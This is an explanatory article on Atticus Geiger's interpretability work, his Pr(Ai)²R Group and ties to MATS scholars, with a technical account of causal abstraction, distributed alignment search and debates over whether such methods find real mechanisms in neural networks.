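# Atticus Geiger, the Pr(Ai)²R Group and MATS scholars: mentorship and research projects

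## Geiger's research group, the MATS program and the records that link them

Atticus Geiger researches interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally and why they produce the outputs they do. In October 2023, two months before finishing a PhD in linguistics at Stanford University, he started a small nonprofit, the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, usually written Pr(Ai)²R Group. Much of his work rests on causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned.

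The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which is separate from Geiger's research group, pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about three months. It calls these participants scholars or, more recently, fellows. Geiger has advised MATS scholars and published with them, but it is harder to establish whether he was ever officially a mentor in the program.

### Stanford and the Pr(Ai)²R Group

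Geiger earned all his degrees at Stanford: a bachelor's in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science, both in 2019, and then a doctorate advised by Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard. His early papers, as listed in his CV from early 2024, tested language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For his undergraduate thesis, he built an artificial dataset from logic, which let him control exactly what a model had to work out. By 2020 he was studying what such models represent internally, and in 2021 he and three colleagues published a paper on causal abstractions of neural networks.

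In the same CV, he describes the group as a remote nonprofit that analyzes and interprets AI models and offers research internships to students internationally. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant to the group of $737,000 over two years, or roughly $370,000 a year, which would pay for a handful of people at most. The grant was for interpretability research led by Geiger, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship program.

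Open Philanthropy's notice of the grant is undated. Geiger lists Open Philanthropy funding for 2023 to 2025, which fits a two-year award at the founding, though the notice could describe a later award. Some Open Philanthropy money had certainly reached him by the end of 2023, because *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges it.

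The mentorship program in the grant is the group's own, not MATS, although MATS has also received money from Open Philanthropy. The funder mentions no partner organization, and the group's internships are remote, whereas MATS brings most of its scholars to an office in Berkeley, California.

### How MATS works

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, has run since late 2021. Applicants pick broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy and governance, then apply to streams within them. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and MATS compares choosing streams to applying to PhD supervisors. The main program is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Each scholar works on a research project, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages with them between meetings. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium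 at the end.

Scholars also have a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning, obstacles and coordination while the mentor guides the research. MATS introduced these managers in the winter 2023–24 cohort. Before that, it offered optional coaching that scholars could book. The managers instead held weekly check-ins and sent structured reports to the mentors.

MATS scholars can apply for an extension that begins about two weeks after the main program. It lasts 6 to 12 months and provides funding and continued mentorship. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the scholars who applied for it.

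MATS had 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025 and planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. In 2026 it also moved to three fellowships a year, and the first autumn program ran from September 28 to December 4. By then more than 527 researchers had trained there, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

MATS mentor is a formal position, and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how it is filled in their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program. Would-be mentors submit an expression of interest. The MATS executive then considers how much the person's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, how much research and mentoring experience the person has, and what they would do otherwise. Each successful candidate gets a number of places for scholars and largely decides who fills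 them. In summer 2023, one mentor found no applicant good enough and accepted nobody. Mentor positions are also competitive, with 115 people applying for summer 2025, about twice the number who served.

### Whether Geiger was a MATS mentor

An official MATS mentor holds a formal post, running a stream alone or with others and supervising its scholars. Other links are looser and don't make someone an official mentor. An informal co-supervisor advises scholars who already have an official mentor. A co-author has contributed to the same paper but may not have supervised anyone. An employer or internship host may have taken someone on years after that person left MATS, or may have taken on someone who never attended.

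The evidence for informal co-supervision is good. Tigges and colleagues studied how language models represent positive and negative feeling, and two of them, Curt Tigges and Oskar John Hollinsworth, were MATS scholars in summer 2023. In the paper's contribution statement, they call Neel Nanda, who now leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, "our mentor as part of SERI MATS". Nanda suggested the initial project brief. They describe Geiger as a "secondary source of mentorship and guidance". He had more background in causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through some intermediate part of a system. He also suggested using a discrete measure of accuracy and testing on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-rated sentences from movie reviews.

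This was real supervision from outside the program's structure, which MATS allows. Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor, tells applicants in MATS's *AI Interpretability* that he usually encourages scholars to work with external researchers when it suits the project.

MATS lists the sentiment paper on its page for the cohort, with Hollinsworth and Tigges as its fellows and Geiger as one of four authors. This doesn't show whether Geiger was a mentor, because Nanda, who certainly was the mentor, is listed in the same way. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* lists all 15 of the cohort's mentors, and Geiger is not among them. He is not among the guest speakers at the cohort's seminars either. The research phase in Berkeley ran from July 10 to September 1, so any advice he gave during those weeks came before his group existed.

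No record from the other cohorts names him as an official mentor, but this is weaker evidence where the records are incomplete. Rocket and colleagues name 23 mentors for winter 2023–24, though elsewhere in the same retrospective they give the number as 20. In May 2024, MATS's homepage listed 24 mentors for the coming summer, seven of them under interpretability, but MATS later put that cohort's total at 40.

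| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Names available to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | all 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 23 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 24 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | none |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | leaders of some streams |

Three further records do not name him. One is *AI Interpretability*, an undated list of six mentors that MATS compiled after its 2024 cohorts. Another is a partial set of mentor profiles from autumn 2026, most of them in biosecurity and forecasting, where he would not be expected to appear. The third is Geiger's own CV, which lists mentoring of graduate students and undergraduates at Stanford but nothing at MATS, though it stops in early 2024. The records checked do not show whether he was a mentor in winter 2024–25, in winter 2026, or in the three cohorts before summer 2023, when he was still a doctoral student. MATS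 announced a confirmed list of mentors for winter 2026 in *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, and that list would be the first place to check.

Where the records have gaps, circumstantial evidence makes it a little less likely that Geiger was appointed in 2024. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS may add little for a mentor who already has a good supply of junior researchers, and Geiger had his own funded internship program. They also wanted less interpretability in future cohorts, after it had taken up 52% of the presentations that winter. An appointment becomes more likely from 2025, because by then Geiger had ties to Goodfire, an interpretability company whose staff mentor in MATS. MATS names Goodfire among its mentors' organizations, and Sharkey, who has moved there, leads a stream in London. A formal post therefore looks unlikely up to the summer of 2024. The lists after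 that are too incomplete to rule one out, but they contain no evidence of one.

Co-authorship is easier to document but is much weaker evidence of supervision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists both Geiger and Joseph Miller, a MATS scholar who gave MATS as his affiliation. MATS credits Miller as its fellow on the paper. But the paper has 29 authors from more than a dozen organizations, so Geiger and Miller may not have worked together at all. As a scholar in the winter 2023–24 cohort, Miller worked on a paper with Alex Turner, one of the cohort's mentors, so Turner probably supervised him in MATS.

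### Goodfire and the state of the group

Geiger almost certainly now works for Goodfire, a company based in San Francisco. In autumn 2025 Goodfire (2025) advertised a three-month fellowship in which each fellow would work with one of its senior researchers, and it listed Geiger's name beside the research direction "Causal analysis". The following year, Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* presented recordings of three talks that "we gave" in a Stanford course on interpretability. The first was Geiger's, on using the language of causality to understand and edit the internal mechanisms of AI models. Neither announcement gives his title or the date he joined. He probably joined between January and autumn 2025, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still gave his affiliation as the Pr(Ai)²R Group that January.

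Geiger may also have mentored junior researchers through the Goodfire fellowship, which, like his own group's internships, has no connection with MATS. Some people do move from MATS to Goodfire. Michael Pearce worked with Sharkey as a MATS scholar in summer 2024 and now applies interpretability to scientific models at Goodfire. He is Geiger's colleague there, not his scholar or a member of his group.

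It is less clear whether the group is still running. In January 2026, Geiger's personal website still called him its principal investigator and did not mention Goodfire. He may hold both positions, or he may not have updated the page, where he directs readers to Google Scholar for anything current. He is still publishing research. ML Anthology's *Geiger, Atticus* lists two papers at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, both on how language models keep track of information in their input. Goodfire cites one of them, on how models follow the beliefs of characters in a story, as an example of its own causal analysis work, so the papers are poor evidence that the group is still active. By Geiger's own dates, the group's Open Philanthropy funding ended in 2025, and there is no sign of a later grant or a new round of internships.

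## How causal abstraction tests an explanation of a neural network

Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. Correct answers don't prove this, because the network could also get them by adding in a different order or by memorizing a table. Geiger's approach tests the claim by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the claimed algorithm predicts.

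### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from other variables. An intervention overrides one variable's rule and sets it to a chosen value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. A simple algorithm is a causal model with a few variables. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input.

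An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a translation between the two still holds under interventions. The translation matches groups of activations to the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. Geiger and colleagues write this condition, in slightly different notation, as τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

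In the addition example, the proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher guesses which activations hold S, then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), where S is 3 and the answer is 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where S is 9 and the answer is 15. In the next step, called an interchange intervention, the researcher reruns the base input but replaces the chosen activations with those from the source run. The same swap in the algorithm sets S to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should answer 12.

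If the network does answer 12, that supports the claim, since 12 is not the correct answer to either input. But this pair of inputs is a weak test. Each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number it replaces, so swapping any two of the three inputs gives 12. A source of (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the swapped activations carry | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
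|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| b only | 9 | 11 |
| c only | 9 | 12 |
| a and b | 12 | 14 |
| a and c | 12 | 15 |
| b and c | 12 | 17 |
| All three | 15 | 20 |

If the network doesn't answer 12, the researcher must reject the claim that these activations play the role of S. The algorithm might still be right, with S stored elsewhere. An answer of 6 suggests that the activations don't affect the output, and 15 suggests that they also carry c. An answer outside the table is harder to interpret, because the swap may have created a mixture of activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this risk.

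Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of two-digit addition, where the variable of interest is the carried digit. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the researcher replaces the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, a network that uses a carry should answer 32 instead of 42. Near the end, Geiger says that designing such counterfactuals well is essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

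Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When the only two possible outputs are equally common, guessing scores about 50%.

### Distributed alignment search

In the example, the researcher knew which activations to swap. Earlier methods searched for them by trying one group of neurons after another, which is slow and fails if a variable is spread over neurons that also hold other information. To solve both problems, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

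They illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), are both true. Each of its two hidden neurons mixes the two inputs, and the network answers "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. The neurons hold about (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Changing the first input to true should change the answer to true. But replacing only the first neuron's value with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". This fails because the network encodes the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which combines both neurons. Swapping only along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true".

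DAS learns such directions from examples. For a layer with d activations and a variable that takes up k directions, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations as the vectors h_base and h_source.
2. Replace the base activations with h' = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base). R is a matrix with k rows and d columns. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.
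3. Let the network finish the base run from h', and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
4. Adjust R slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with many other pairs.

R(h_source − h_base) is the difference between the two runs along the k directions, and Rᵀ converts that difference back into a change in the d activations. Because the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so Rh' = Rh_source. The new vector h' therefore matches the source along the k directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. For the addition network, the k directions should encode S but not c.

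Training changes only R. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, and the researcher chooses the layer and k beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of DAS that also learns k, and others have since automated more of the search. Researchers can also use the same kind of objective to train the network itself, a method called interchange intervention training.

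Training adjusts R to make swaps succeed, so a high score on the training pairs may show only that R fits those pairs. Researchers need to test R on held-out pairs, preferably on inputs with different content. In the addition case, they could train on some numbers and test on others.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. These scores are the best of three runs on training data, so they may be somewhat too high.

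Their second experiment shows why even a perfect score needs a follow-up. They took a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and looked for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS again reached 100%, but a second rotation, trained to split up the directions DAS had found, recovered the identities of the individual words with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. An addition network could likewise store a and b separately, and every swap in the table would give the same result as if it had stored their sum. In the matching task, the same kind of split scored about 50%, so there the network did seem to represent the relation itself.

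They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The small networks support that reading, but the large ones suggest that DAS can find a partly successful alignment in a random network if the network is large enough.

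### What the 2025 theory paper adds

*Causal Abstraction*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) published in May 2025, gives DAS a firmer theoretical basis. Earlier theory dealt with interventions that replace a variable's rule outright, and these can't isolate a quantity spread over overlapping groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that modify the existing rule instead. To constrain these interventions, they single out families in which interventions on different variables can happen in either order and a second intervention on the same variable undoes the first. They call a set of features modular if interventions on it behave this way after a reversible redescription of the network.

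The paper also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, since a trained network will rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. To measure it, a researcher chooses three things:

- how to score the similarity between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state
- how likely each intervention is to come up in the test
- how to combine the scores into one number

IIA scores each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. Someone worried about rare failures could use the worst case instead. The authors leave the choice to the user, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input but allow a less faithful one for others.

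Researchers can also use causal abstraction to describe other interpretability methods in common terms. Causal mediation analysis tests whether an input affects the output through an intermediate variable. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to similar inputs, compares only inputs and outputs, so it provides no evidence about the steps between them. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, supply candidate features for researchers to intervene on. Describing the methods this way makes it easier to see what evidence each provides, but it doesn't make their results correct.

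The paper lists Geiger, Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan under the Pr(Ai)²R Group and its other seven authors under Stanford. The group therefore contributed to the theory as well as to experiments that apply it, although the affiliations don't show what each person did.

### Whether any algorithm can fit any network

DAS uses linear maps, but Geiger and colleagues chose not to build linearity into the theory because they worried that it was "too restrictive". They pointed to simple recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, with no limits on the translation and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. Julian Minder had support from MATS, and he and his coauthors thank Geiger for feedback.

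Their main assumption is that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. The activations then identify the input exactly, so a flexible enough map can look up the input and relabel the activations with whatever values the algorithm would compute. They also assume that every layer can still lead to any of the possible outputs, so the map can send each swapped state to activations that produce the required answer. They describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that the map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data.

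Their experiments suggest that similar maps are learnable in practice. They repeated the matching task and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS paper. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer for the algorithm that checks each pair, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then has to complete a sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone. The correct answer is "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so such a score can't be evidence that the model has learned the algorithm.

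This is a serious problem for unrestricted causal abstraction, but less of one for DAS as researchers normally use it. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the linear map itself may also learn part of the task. Researchers separately dispute whether linear maps can find misleading subspaces. A high IIA doesn't establish that the network stores the variable linearly, so anyone who uses DAS has to defend that assumption.

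Geiger's closest thing to a reply came a month later in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an old one in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if its states map onto the computation's states, and critics objected that a loose enough mapping makes this condition trivial to meet. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that requiring mappings to respect cause and effect still leaves the question of which ones to allow. They argue that the best way to approach this question is through generalization and prediction, so a good mapping should help predict what the system does in new cases.

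Sutter and colleagues have evidence that partly supports this. A nonlinear map they trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with others, which showed that the map was a poor explanation. But many of their other maps, including maps for random networks, did generalize to unseen pairs. Generalization is a useful test only if the new cases differ enough from the old ones, and neither paper gives a rule for how different they must be.

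### The statistical critique

In December 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues raised a broader objection in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks.

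They make three complaints about causal abstraction. First, researchers estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, and often from a search with random elements, yet usually report a single number with no margin of error. Second, researchers should compare that number with the score from randomized networks. Third, a high IIA for one algorithm doesn't rule out an equally high IIA for an incompatible one, a problem that Méloux and others had already raised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

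The comparison doesn't require many random networks. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomized versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In one of their own tests, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from activations) to detect positive or negative sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions. This is strong evidence against careless use of probes, but less direct evidence about DAS, which they didn't test. For DAS, they rely mainly on earlier work, including that of Sutter and colleagues.

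They also acknowledge that interchange interventions have some value. In their example, a network copies an input bit to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who only switches parts off would find that either A or B alone explains the behavior. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, as an interchange intervention would, the output becomes 1. The explanation that uses only B fails to predict this, so the swap rules it out. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which swaps will distinguish between rival explanations.

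Geiger does not appear to have replied directly. His framework can accommodate most of these demands, since researchers using it already have to specify a distribution of interventions and a summary statistic, and the 2023 DAS paper did include random networks. But that was an informal check on one task, and the critics are right that it is not a significance test. Their point about rival algorithms is harder to answer, because showing that a network implements one particular algorithm takes evidence that distinguishes it from the rivals, and a high IIA for a favored hypothesis doesn't provide that.

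### Testing the metrics on systems with known explanations

No one knows the correct explanation of a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation that scores well on a metric is correct. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (July 2026) avoided this problem in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by building ten simulated systems whose correct explanations they knew. The systems included gas particles that follow a gas law, an early microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. They also made incorrect explanations for each system and checked whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish them from the correct ones.

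Metrics based on causal abstraction did best overall, which is notable because the team includes some of the theory's main critics. IIA itself did poorly in the harder tests, detecting two of the six subtle errors that the researchers planted. It checks only the final output, so an explanation can get intermediate steps wrong and still pass. It also doesn't disturb the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

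Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error, which also perturbs those supposedly irrelevant parts. It detected all six errors, while versions without that step missed two. On most systems it needed about 30 interventions. Rare errors take more tests to find with any such method. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of finding one.

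Geiger doesn't seem to have responded to this study either, but it fits his theory better than it fits his usual metric, IIA. The JMLR paper treats IIA as one measure among many, so researchers could adopt the new metric without changing the theory. Finding the translation is harder. DAS has to learn one, whereas Méloux and colleagues built theirs by hand, and they acknowledge that their metric alone can't rule out a translation contrived to pass the test.

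## Studies by MATS scholars that involved Geiger or tested his methods

MATS scholars began working with DAS within months of its publication in 2023. Two of them, with advice from Geiger, used it to study sentiment in language models. Two others in the same cohort argued that DAS can find directions a network doesn't normally use, which led to a public dispute. A later MATS project fixed a weakness in interchange intervention training, the method Geiger and others developed for training a network to implement a chosen algorithm.

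### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction in a model's activations that runs from negative to positive feeling. Nanda mentored Hollinsworth, who studied the direction itself, and Tigges, who traced how the models use it. The team used GPT-2 Small and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which were small even in 2023.

They wrote short movie reviews from a template, varying only an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". For each review, they recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The simplest of their five methods subtracted the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. DAS was the only method that used the effect of swaps on the model's output.

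All five methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction scored at most about 0.02.

This agreement doesn't show that a model uses the direction, so they also ran interchange interventions. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping along the DAS direction reversed the model's preference on all of the template reviews, even with adjectives that were not in the training set. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the real movie reviews that Geiger had suggested, it reversed the preference 53.5% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four methods and 0.6% for a random direction. These figures are for the best layer, so they are somewhat inflated. DAS did worse on the real reviews with two or three directions (49% and 39%), which suggests that it used the extra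 directions to fit the template.

To measure how much Pythia-2.8b depends on the direction, they removed it from every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer. They tested only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance (38 of 50 points).

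Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the total loss. A comma expresses no feeling, so the model must have gathered sentiment from the surrounding words and stored it there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average value caused a 19-point drop, which suggests that most of the relevant information there lay along the sentiment direction. By another measure, the commas' share of the effect was only about a quarter. The gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas.

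Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern in short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel about a gala. They held the model's attention patterns fixed, then swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences. Swapping only the activations at the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, and swapping only those at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%.

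Punctuation mattered more when the preference was further back in the text. With no filler after each preference, swapping the period had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrase before it. The ratio rose to 1.15 with 22 tokens of filler.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might combine several more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this possibility by comparing positive and negative accounts of the same event while varying how the text uses the sentiment. It accepts the shared direction, citing 2025 research in which simple linear classifiers could read sentiment from many layers of LLaMA models of different sizes, but suggests that one direction may not capture sentiment fully. The original finding has therefore held up as a first approximation, though the 2025 classifiers show only that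 the information is present, not that the models use it.

### Whether DAS finds pathways that a network doesn't use

Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS might overfit or push activations outside their normal range. They cited Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, scholars in the same cohort who also worked under Nanda. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that a swap can produce the right output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

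Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it always holds 0, though any other value would affect the output.

Suppose a researcher swaps from a source with x = 3 into a base with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

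1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (3, 0, 3). Along the chosen direction, they measure 1/√2 and 3/√2.
2. The difference is √2. Moving the base by √2 along the direction adds (1, 1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1).
3. The output is 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

The network outputs 3, just as it would if the researcher had replaced x, but the third unit still holds 1. The swap used the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant unit. Swapping either of those units alone would have left the output at 1.

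Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, which it should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, which processes each token separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that appeared to carry the name's position.

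The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name and, in brackets, the share of answers that changed to the wrong name. A drop above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
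| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the part that the main name-copying heads ignore made little difference. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so the MLP result is not just DAS memorizing its training examples.

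Their best evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. They trained DAS on its activations and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This shifted the model's preference even more than the original direction had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must depend largely on the layer's position in the network. Any layer between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it might provide a similar pathway.

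### The reply from Geiger and his colleagues

Geiger contributed to both sides of the dispute. In the November 2023 version of the objection, Makelov and colleagues thank him for helping to write parts of the paper and for his "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". In January 2024 he and six others, most of them at Stanford, published a rebuttal after Makelov, Lange and Nanda gave feedback on a draft. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) then published the objection at ICLR under its original title, with Geiger as a co-author. Geiger's early 2024 CV lists the rebuttal but not the objection, and MATS credits the objection to its three original authors.

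In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as reflecting how networks really spread information across units. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject the third unit, which is the correct direction in the toy network. Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), cannot affect the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their formula, a swap from x = 3 into x = 1 along this remainder gives 1.4 instead of 3, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

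This counterexample works only if the remainder is left shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then exactly 3. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. However, the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, lies along the same line, so that direction also passes the test after rescaling. With a single output, the test can't distinguish the two directions. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

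Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its axes gives the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit. In a real model, they base the distinction on the boundaries between components, since attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. They also accept that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, and that a swap could disturb one of them, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every layer along the path. The random-weights result supports their view, although it doesn't prove that the trained MLP lacks such signals.

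Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that the swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their earlier work on the language model Alpaca, IIA was around 85%. They also object to measuring the drop in preference, because it can reach 50% without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in this task GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a drop of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, a large change for one component. Even so, a researcher who required a high IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction.

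The two groups also disagree about an experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that nobody tested it on other facts. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as evidence of how the model stores facts. But Makelov and colleagues also showed that swaps along these directions closely resemble small edits to a layer's weights. This helps explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them, even if the directions don't work for other facts.

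When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups disagree mostly about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues show that a change in output doesn't establish where a network normally stores a variable. Wu and colleagues show that calling a direction illusory requires first deciding which parts of the network count as units, but they don't show that DAS is safe to use in any layer.

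Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap, and checking how the model reads and writes the direction DAS finds. The sentiment study already met much of this standard, since its directions were in the residual stream and simpler methods found similar ones.

### Training networks with known algorithms

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to implement algorithms they had chosen, so that they could test interpretability methods against known answers. MATS lists Rohan Gupta and Thomas Kwa as its fellows on the project, which they carried out in the winter 2023–24 cohort. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, proposed the idea and mentored them. Geiger was not an author, but the project builds on interchange intervention training, which he and others introduced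 in 2022.

In that method, researchers decide in advance which part of a network should hold each of the algorithm's variables. During training, they swap those parts between inputs and penalize the network when its output differs from the algorithm's output after the same swap. They never swap parts with no assigned variable, so those parts can still influence the answer.

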